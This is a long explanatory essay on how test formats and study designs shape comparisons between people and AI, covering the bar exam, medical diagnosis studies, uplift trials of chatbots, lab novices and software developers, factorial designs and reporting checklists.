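Many of the people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower on average than other candidates. GPT-4 looked like one of the best when compared with February test-takers. It ranked in the middle on the whole exam when compared with people who passed and were about to become lawyers, and near the bottom on essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions are.

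These figures are out of date, and current models are much stronger. GPT-4's score was a pass whichever group it was compared with. Many readers took the announcement to mean that GPT-4 knew more law than newly qualified lawyers, but only the last row is relevant to that claim.

### Doctors without a search engine

In 2025, Microsoft reported that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while experienced doctors got about 20%. For the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI got a short description of the patient, asked questions and ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis. The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and worked on a subset of the most recent cases.

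The doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Microsoft acknowledged that they might have used such help in their normal work, but said it wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. Allowing searches might also have led the doctors straight to the published case and its answer.

Banning outside sources makes sense for measuring what doctors can do from memory, but it puts them at a greater disadvantage than a language model. The model has absorbed a huge amount of medical literature in training, while doctors learn to look up what they don't often need. The participants were also generalists, who would normally send patients with such unusual diseases to a specialist.

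MAI-DxO gave the AI a substitute for colleagues by making a language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. But the panel accounts for only a small part of the AI's lead, because OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without it.

A Google study gives some idea of how much a search engine might have helped. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues gave 20 doctors 302 cases from the same journal and asked them to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Without help, the doctors' lists included the right diagnosis about a third of the time. With search engines and other standard resources, this rose to 44%. Lists from Google's medical language model alone included it 59% of the time.

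The AI's lead fell from about 25 points to 15 when the doctors could search. Some of the doctors' improvement could have come from looking at the case again, since they made a first list without help before they searched. If search also added ten points in Microsoft's experiment, the doctors there would score about 30%, and MAI-DxO would still be 55 points ahead.

So the lack of a search engine probably explains little of Microsoft's result. Access to the right specialist might have made a much bigger difference, but neither study measured that. The result is good evidence that the system is better than an unaided generalist at diagnosing rare and puzzling diseases from a written record. It is weaker evidence that the system would outperform a generalist in a hospital, who can ask someone else about a puzzling case.

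### Practice for people, examples for models

The doctors in Microsoft's study had less help than they would have at work. By contrast, the people in an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues got training and feedback that the models didn't. The experiment tested nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nouns in between. The people did better than the models, but their lead disappeared once Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts.

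Lampinen also went back to the human data to see how people had done at the beginning of the experiment. On the most difficult sentences, they may have done no better than chance at first. The apparent human advantage in grammar could therefore be at least partly due to practice.

Ying and colleagues cite this work to show that people and models need carefully matched conditions. Here, that could mean testing both without preparation or preparing both. The first shows how well they handle an unfamiliar task with little guidance, while the second shows how well they can do it once they understand what the tester wants.

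For most jobs, the second comparison is more relevant. A new employee usually gets some training, and a company that uses an AI model can put instructions and examples in the prompt. If the company would spend a week training the employee, it should also spend some time on the prompt before deciding which does the work better.

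## If AI beats people on a test, does it also help them with the task?

An AI that beats people on a test does not necessarily help them with the task. The test measures how well each works alone. Someone who uses an AI also has to explain the problem to it, judge its answer and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. But an AI that loses to people can still help them if it is right in cases where they tend to be wrong.

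Uplift is the change in people's results when they get access to an AI. Uplift studies measure it by comparing people working with an AI to people working without it, or with a different one. Most are randomised trials, which assign the AI by chance so that the keenest or most skilled workers don't all end up in one group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the word "uplift" a misnomer, because access to an AI sometimes makes people do worse. Organisations also disagree about its meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful uses by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one version of a model to the next.

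### Why a lead does not determine the uplift

Take a test with right and wrong answers, on which a person works out an answer and then sees the AI's. Let G be the share of questions that only the AI gets right, and L the share that only the person gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap between them, so

lead = G − L

The uplift also depends on what the person does when the two disagree. Let a be the chance that the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and b the chance of switching when only the person is right. Then

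uplift = a × G − b × L

Suppose an AI and a person each answer the same 100 questions. Both get 45 right, only the AI gets another 40 right, only the person gets another 10 right, and both miss the last 5. Working alone, the AI leads by 30 points, 85 to 55, but the uplift (the change in the person's score when they use the AI) could still be almost anything.

| What the person does with the AI's answers | a | b | Score with AI | Uplift |
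|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts them | 100% | 100% | 85 | +30 |
| Accepts them only when they are right | 100% | 0% | 95 | +40 |
| Accepts half of them, right or wrong | 50% | 50% | 70 | +15 |
| Ignores them | 0% | 0% | 55 | 0 |
| Rejects most good ones and accepts most bad ones | 10% | 60% | 53 | −2 |

The lead can't be worked out from the uplift either. If the person accepted a quarter of this AI's good corrections and half of its bad ones, the uplift would be 5 points. A much weaker AI that trails the person by 20 points (G = 10, L = 30) would also give an uplift of 5 points if the person accepted 80% of its good corrections and 10% of its bad ones.

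The formula assumes that the AI gives the same answer no matter who asks. In a real conversation, the answer depends on what the user types, so a poor description of the problem can make the AI less accurate. When the outcome measured is working time, the person can lose time writing instructions and checking results even if every answer is right.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that measured this kind of help. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the British adult population. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do next, such as seeing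 a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three AI chatbots, while a control group used anything else they liked, such as a web search or their own judgement.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using a chatbot named relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44%. The control group did just as well, even though the models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge.

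Bean and colleagues found that both users and chatbots contributed to the failure. Users often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. The chatbots could give very different advice when a question was phrased slightly differently, and The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) adds that they sometimes gave false information. Their replies also mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. In terms of the formula, the missing details and inconsistent advice made the AI's answers worse, and the mixed replies made people less likely to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

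A medical exam question removes most of the difficulty of describing a case, because its writer has already picked out the facts that matter. Someone describing their symptoms at home might mention a headache and a party but not a stiff neck.

Bean and colleagues compared their results with standard ways of testing models without human users, and found that good scores on those tests did not predict good results with real users. Using a second language model to play the patient avoids recruiting 1,298 people, but it can miss the same problem. A simulated patient that reports its symptoms clearly and follows sensible advice won't make the mistakes that real users made. To predict the result, it would have to leave out the same details and misunderstand the same sentences as real users, and designers can't know which ones until they have watched people.

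The study's format limits what we can conclude from it. Participants judged written scenarios, and someone who is actually ill may notice more, or panic. The control group could use the web, so the result means that chatbots added nothing to what people could already find, but they might still help someone with no other source. Better models might close the gap by asking for missing details, as a doctor does, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that they had closed it.

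### Novices in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, raising concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that score this well also help novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

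The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so. This difference could easily be due to chance.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI, relative to the control group's, runs from about a quarter of that rate to 2.6 times it.

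The all-or-nothing outcome also didn't count partial progress. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control group's, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these novices and models, a modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely.

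Experts write the questions in written biology tests in technical terms, and the answers are text. The novices in this trial had to know what to ask, spot wrong replies and then do the lab work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful on the one task with enough successes to check.

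### Developers who thought they were faster

In software, METR found that AI made experienced developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, most of them two hours or less. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

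The measured effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

after an adjustment for how long the developers had expected each task to take. S came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

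The adjustment makes a noticeable difference. Without it, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks also happened to be slightly harder.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, where the AI was less helpful. The AI slowed developers down even though it could do much of the job by itself. When METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help, its code often worked, though none of it was ready to merge.

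The result is weak evidence about developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates that repeat trials might find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It puts the probability of a slowdown between 66% and 79%. The developers' error about their own speed is harder to dismiss, because they estimated a similar speedup both before and after weeks of experience. That error is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

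### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers completed more than 800 tasks, but by February 2026 METR had concluded that the design no longer gave a reliable answer (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
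| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The data therefore lacked the most enthusiastic AI users and the tasks best suited to AI.

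In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. Using AI for everything would reduce the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent in the background while they worked on something else, and then could not say how long either job took.

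METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the table shows, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material acceleration. That is plausible, since most of these biases understate the benefit. But both intervals for late 2025 include zero, so the case for a speed-up rests partly on what developers told METR, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

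### One task, two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). The pilot randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

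People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Participants could not hold back tasks, and they had no reason to refuse, because both groups had a capable model. But the pilot did not compare either model with working alone. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed at reaching the same result, and 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made no difference.

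The speed-up was also measured on one job and at one level of achievement. With an easier target, both groups might have reached it within the first hour. A program's running time is easy to measure, so Fable 5 might have less of an advantage in research that depends on judgement.

### Uplift studies have formats too

The four experiments differ in almost every condition that could affect the outcome.

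| Study | Tasks | Outcome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Set medical scenarios | Right condition, right next step | Web search or own judgement |
| Hong and colleagues | Set laboratory tasks | Completion within eight weeks | Internet with AI blocked |
| Becker and colleagues | Chosen by the developers | Working time, as they reported it | No generative AI, but search engines allowed |
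| METR's pilot | One set programming task | Progress per hour of human time | An older AI model |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a way to sort the problems such choices cause. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles, four of which are long established in social science. The principles cover whether the outcome measures what the claim is about, whether the AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics are strong enough, and whether outsiders can check the work.

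Whether AI saves time can depend on whether a study measures the person's working time or the total time to finish the job. Suppose a developer needs two hours to do a job by hand. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for three hours in between. The developer's working time falls by 75%, but the job finishes an hour and a half later. Working time is the better measure if the developer has other work to do, and total time is better if a customer is waiting for the fix.

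A speed-up can also overstate the gain in value, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. In a list of its research, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a chart page in one hour instead of 20. That is a twentyfold speed-up, but without AI the developer would have spent the hour fixing a bug instead. If the page is worth 50% more than the bug fix, the gain in value is only 50%.

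In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Among the 349 technical workers who answered, the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is that large.

**Did the AI cause the difference?** Participants know whether they have AI, and those without it may give up early, try harder to prove a point, or use it secretly. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. People who are allowed to use AI may also choose not to. In the developer trial, they didn't use it on about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore first report the effect of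 being offered AI, then separately report the effect among those who used it.

If only one group gets training, the effect of the training can be mistaken for uplift from the AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour course on using language models before dividing them into groups, so the course could not favour either side. The amount of training also affects what the trial measures. A short course is realistic for ordinary beginners, while a trial with highly practised users would come closer to showing the most that the AI could contribute.

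The developer trial studied people who knew their code very well, and Becker and colleagues expected that AI might help much more in an unfamiliar project. Letting participants choose their own tasks makes a study more like real work, but they can then hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Assigned tasks prevent this, but they may not draw on the project knowledge that makes an experienced developer fast.

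**Are the statistics strong enough?** For new claims about AI, the guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The 19% slowdown would not pass, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero. At this threshold, a trial with 30 people in each group would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Many trials are not much larger. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them had a median of 110 participants.

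The researchers did not expect to publish three of those 16 trials, for security or commercial reasons, so outsiders may be unable to check them. Leaving them out could make the published average too high or too low.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. For the developer trial, the statement would read roughly like this: for 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, permission to use the AI tools of early 2025 increased completion time by an estimated 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI. A headline saying that AI makes programmers slower omits nearly all of these details. The template is useful, but the guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them as a whole makes studies better.

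### Are trials out of date when they appear?

A common objection to uplift studies is that they take too long. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published it six months later, the companies had released stronger models. Two new models also came out during the trial, and participants could use them. That kept the test realistic, but it meant that the AI being studied changed during the trial. Limiting participants to the models available at the start would have made the result easier to interpret but even more out of date.

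The objection is right about the size of an effect. METR's estimate for returning developers went from 19% slower with AI in early 2025 to 18% faster in late 2025. Both figures are uncertain, but the first is not a sound basis for predicting how much today's models help a programmer. The laboratory result is also not a good reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

Other findings go out of date more slowly. People struggle to know what to tell a chatbot partly because they lack medical knowledge. A new model doesn't change that, although one that asks better questions can make up for it. The performance of a control group without AI also remains useful. A researcher from the laboratory trial made this point in a post for METR (2026), noting that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. If a later trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, readers could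 compare it with a baseline of about 7% and see that AI had more than tripled the completion rate. The low completion rates also surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

Benchmarks would give faster results than trials, but they measure something different. A model's score or time horizon can be ready within days of release without showing whether a user would benefit. Trials can show how far gains on benchmarks carry over to people, but they need to be run regularly to do this. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running them every six months, and says that the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them, not money.

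Repeating a trial is easier when the task stays the same. METR could give its programming task to new participants with each new model and compare their results with those of earlier groups, if the participants were similar and had not seen the task before. A control group without AI will be harder to maintain, because as people get used to working with AI, those who agree to work without it will become less typical and may be out of practice.

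Companies could also build a trial into a launch. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested phased rollouts as one solution. An employer that plans to give all its staff a new model could give it to a randomly chosen half of them a month early, and compare the two halves while the model is still new.

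## How can a study report how much its result depends on format?

A study can test both people and the AI in more than one format and report which scored higher, and by how much, in each. Readers can then look up the format closest to the work they care about. Scores for the AI alone in several formats, such as those from Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, do not show the full effect of format on the comparison.

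The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the target conditions: what materials, time and help the worker has, and who judges the result.
2. List the ways in which the test differs from those conditions, and mark the ones that could favour one side.
3. Pick the two or three most suspect differences and test both people and the AI each way.
4. Report the lead in every format tested, with its margin of error.
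5. State the claim together with its conditions.

The target conditions have to come first. Researchers who choose them after seeing the scores can pick whichever ones suit the result.

### Eight formats of one test

In a hypothetical example, a repair firm wants to know whether an AI diagnoses machine breakdowns better than its engineers. An engineer normally gets photographs, sound recordings and scanned manuals, spends about a day on the case, and writes one report. Experts mark the reports out of 100.

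Researchers begin with a test that is easier to run. Both sides read a typed summary of the case and have one hour. The AI is judged on the best report from four runs, and people are judged on the best report from four engineers working separately. The AI leads by 20 points.

The researchers then test every combination of these conditions and their alternatives. Using the original materials lowers the AI's lead by 14 points, allowing eight hours lowers it by 16, and counting a single report lowers it by 6.

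| Medium | Time | Reports | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed summary | 1 hour | Best of four | 20 | +20 |
| Typed summary | 1 hour | One | 20 − 6 | +14 |
| Original materials | 1 hour | Best of four | 20 − 14 | +6 |
| Typed summary | 8 hours | Best of four | 20 − 16 | +4 |
| Original materials | 1 hour | One | 20 − 14 − 6 | 0 |
| Typed summary | 8 hours | One | 20 − 16 − 6 | −2 |
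| Original materials | 8 hours | Best of four | 20 − 14 − 16 | −10 |
| Original materials | 8 hours | One | 20 − 14 − 16 − 6 | −16 |

The AI is ahead in four formats, level in one and behind in three. Its mean lead is 2 points, but that doesn't show that the two sides are about equal. In the last row, which matches the firm's work, the engineers are 16 points ahead. For a firm that answers typed questions from customers within an hour, the second row is more relevant, and there the AI is 14 points ahead.

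To find out which choice matters most, the researchers can split up the variance of the eight leads. They subtract the mean from each lead, square the results and average them:

(18² + 12² + 4² + 2² + 2² + 4² + 12² + 18²) / 8 = 976 / 8 = 122

Each choice contributes the square of half its effect. Time, for example, puts four leads 8 points above the average and the other four 8 points below it, so it contributes 8² = 64.

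| Choice | Effect on the lead | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −16 | 8² = 64 | 52% |
| Medium | −14 | 7² = 49 | 40% |
| Attempts | −6 | 3² = 9 | 7% |

The contributions add up to 122, and the shares fall short of 100% only because of rounding. Both depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. If the researchers had compared one hour with two hours instead of eight, time would probably have contributed less.

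The shares also depend on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, argues that test scores can show who is better but not by how much, because ten points can mean a small gain in ability in one part of the scale and a huge one in another. Stretching part of the scale would leave the same side ahead in each of the eight formats, but it could change the mean and the shares.

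### When the effects do not add up

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen conditions. Researchers could instead start from the +20 format and change one condition at a time. That would give leads of +6, +4 and +14, from which they could predict a lead of −16 for all three changes together.

The prediction is right only if the effects of the two changes add together, which they may not. Engineers who can hear the recording might find most faults within an hour, so seven more hours would help them less than it would help engineers with a typed summary. Suppose changing both the medium and the time lowers the lead by 22 points instead of 30. The last two rows then become −2 and −8, and the firm's engineers are only 8 points ahead. Statisticians call this an interaction, and researchers can find it only by testing the two changes together.

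A factorial design also makes better use of participants. Suppose the study divides 100 engineers into four groups of 25, one for each combination of medium and time. Studying the number of attempts requires no extra groups, because the researchers can draw sets of four reports at random and average the best score from each set.

To estimate how time affects the human score, the researchers compare the 50 people who had one hour with the 50 who had eight, with a margin of error of about 8 points. They can use the same 100 people to estimate the effect of the medium just as precisely. If they changed one condition at a time, they would have to split the 100 people into three groups of about 33, and the margin would be about 10 points.

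### Generalizability theory and specification curves

Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores by source, such as the questions, the graders or the day of the test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which combines all of these into a single error term. Generalizability theory treats the conditions in a study as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how well the result would hold under other conditions from that pool.

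The same figures can help researchers plan a study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, uses them to work out whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. Suppose the AI's lead varies between formats with a variance of 122, and between repeated runs in the same format with a variance of 40. With f formats and r runs in each, the error variance of the average lead is

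122 / f + 40 / (f × r)

Eight runs in one format give a variance of 127. Splitting them evenly across four formats lowers the variance to 35.5 and the typical error from about 11 points to 6. More runs in a single format could never bring the variance below 122.

This calculation suits a claim about formats in general. The repair firm has only one set of target conditions, so averaging in other formats would make its answer worse. The firm still needs more than one run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that a study with one run per condition can't measure its noise, and so can't separate noise from a real interaction. The paper used three runs per condition.

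A specification curve shows the results of every defensible set of choices, from lowest to highest, and marks the choices behind each result. The table of eight leads is a small specification curve laid out vertically. Researchers originally used the method to analyse the same data in different ways, a practice also called multiverse analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) lists some typical choices, such as which participants to exclude and how to handle missing data.

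Researchers can also vary some format choices without collecting new data, as *H-ARC* did with its human scores and reanalyses did with METR's time horizons. But they would need new data to find out how people given a one-hour test would have done with eight hours.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published analysis with other reasonable choices and used a curve to compare the results. Only a few versions gave results like the original. How the analysis handled time strongly affected the outcome, while another statistical setting made hardly any difference.

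Researchers disagree about how to read these curves. *IPMAN* (2026) reports that some look at the spread of results and others look at which choices cause the spread. The second approach is safer for comparisons between people and AI, because researchers can distort a count of results by adding similar formats. Suppose the researchers in the example also test limits of 15 and 30 minutes, and the leads are the same as with one hour. The AI is then ahead in ten of 16 formats instead of four of eight, and its mean lead rises from 2 points to 6, although nothing has changed for a firm that allows eight hours.

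### What these methods have found about language models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) combines several of these methods. Six AI models took four safety benchmarks, which covered properties such as social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, while the scaffold explained only 0.5%.

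The share for scaffolds is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the gap between the two models changed by 35.6 points. If one change of format can affect two language models so differently, we have little reason to assume that it will affect a model and a person equally.

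In a smaller experiment, Gringras replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones. Scores rose by about 5 points on the bias benchmark and 20 on sycophancy, but fell by 9 on MMLU. Software read off the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the answer form and the grading.

Other studies differ on which conditions matter most. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the choice of AI judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, when each question had one answer and one judge. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tried three styles of prompt and found that they contributed little variance compared with other sources. Researchers can't assume that the conditions that matter most in one study will also matter most on another task.

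These analyses are mostly about AI systems. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability* includes people, but as graders who mark a Chinese language exam alongside language models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested both people and models on the correct forms of invented words in four languages. In English, people averaged 84.8% and the model Mistral scored 100%, but models generally did not beat people in Greek or Catalan. The overall result also depended on which models were included. People did significantly better than the models when the older model BERT was included, because BERT got almost nothing right.

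Two other studies show that such a design can include people. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gave 30 psychological tasks to 97 people and three AI models through the same browser pages. The models received screenshots, and software turned their replies into clicks and key presses. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning models, tested 195 people on four versions of a task. In one version they solved problems, and in the others they graded solutions. People were least accurate at spotting flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, so the form of the task changed the human score too.

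### A table for both sides

A study that can afford only one format can at least describe it fully. Eight rows cover most of the conditions that have changed results in earlier comparisons. For the invented study of engineers, the table might look like this:

| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Typed summary, or original materials | The same two versions |
| Time | Limit of 1 or 8 hours, about 10 minutes used | Limit of 1 or 8 hours, on average 55 minutes or 6 hours used |
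| Attempts | One run, or the best of four | One engineer, or the best of four |
| Tools | Parts database, no internet | Parts database, no internet |
| Instructions | Two-page guide and three sample reports | The same, plus a practice case |
| Grading | Two senior engineers, who do not know the author | The same |
| People | No people; exact model version and settings | 100 engineers from four firms, with at least three years' experience; six quit |
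| Cost | $4 per run, plus $30 to type each summary | $45 an hour, plus $30 to type each summary |

Readers can see that only people received the practice case. They can also see that the AI used ten minutes of its eight hours, so a longer limit would not have helped it.

The claim should then include the conditions that changed the result. The researchers could write that engineers scored 16 points higher than the AI when both had up to eight hours to write one report from the original materials, but the AI scored 14 points higher with a typed summary and a one-hour limit. The claim "AI outperforms engineers" would be wrong for half of the formats tested and for the firm that asked.

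### The table from the informatics olympiad

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* printed a real table of this kind in October 2026. It compares the contestants' conditions with those of GPT-5.5 on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. In shortened form, it reads:

| | Contestants | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scores averaged per problem | 334 to 366 contestants | 81 runs |
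| Time | Five hours a day for three problems | One response per run |
| Submissions per problem | Up to 50 | One |
| Feedback | Results for each part after every submission | None |
| Score | Best result on each part, added up | Score of the single submission |

The average contestant scored about 37 or 38 out of 100 on each problem. The AI did much better on Prisoner Challenge, averaging 67, but worse on Message (31) and Migrations (25).

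The table shows that contestants could correct their programs after seeing which parts had failed, but the AI could not. Giving the AI the same chance would probably increase its lead on Prisoner Challenge and might reduce or reverse its deficits on the others. The study calls the comparison "descriptive context" and suggests another test in which the AI can see its results and resubmit.

But the table has no row for tools, cost or instructions, and the instructions affected the AI's scores. The AI was given one of nine rewritten versions of the problem statement, each used for nine runs, and never the official one. On Prisoner Challenge, its average ranged from 58 with a version written like a lesson to 79 with one that described a competition against other AI solvers. Gold medallists averaged 77, so whether the AI beat them depended on the version. Its average over all nine versions was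 10 points lower than theirs.

With all nine versions of the prompt, the AI was ahead of the average contestant on Prisoner Challenge and behind on the other two problems, so this comparison is much less sensitive to the prompt than the comparison with gold medallists. Nine runs per prompt is also a small sample, and reporting only the 79 would mean picking the best of nine results after seeing them.

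Even a complete table of conditions can leave out whether the questions were already public. All three problems were public before GPT-5.5's training data ended, and the AI did best on the oldest one. It may have seen solutions, though three problems are too few to tell. A study that uses public questions should say so next to its table.

### What other reporting proposals add

The best-known proposal is to publish the result for every question. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) make it in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, arguing that a single average hides where a system fails. One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but it got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also recommend breaking results down by relevant features, designing tests that vary those features, and publishing information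 about the questions themselves. They cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

Results for each question can change what readers conclude from a comparison between people and AI. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, but the missed cancers are a reason to keep them alongside the AI.

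Burnell and colleagues' approach shows how the lead depends on the questions, but not how it depends on the test conditions. For example, publishing every answer from a one-hour typed test doesn't show what would happen with eight hours or the original materials. Labeling the features of each question also takes work, and small subgroups can produce differences by chance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closer to reporting format effects. It asks developers to report a model's results under alternative conditions, or say that they did not test any, and to disclose important differences between the AI's test and the human one. In its invented sample report, a model scores 47.3% in the standard condition and 63.7% with a scaffold, more resources and the best of five answers. The experts in the example score 62%. The model moves from about 15 points behind them to about 2 points ahead, but only the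 AI's conditions have changed. To measure the format effect, the developers would also have to give the experts more time and attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

Other proposals deal with missing details about the AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that test language models, and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on or off. The paper's 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, is meant to get researchers to report such settings. It would help with the last step of the procedure, as would the template for stating results from the guidelines for randomised trials.

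Checklists work only if people fill them in, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software to collect what developers and testers have already published. Across about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the token limit. The software can flag these missing settings but can't recover them if nobody recorded them. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

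### Why rankings of models are not enough

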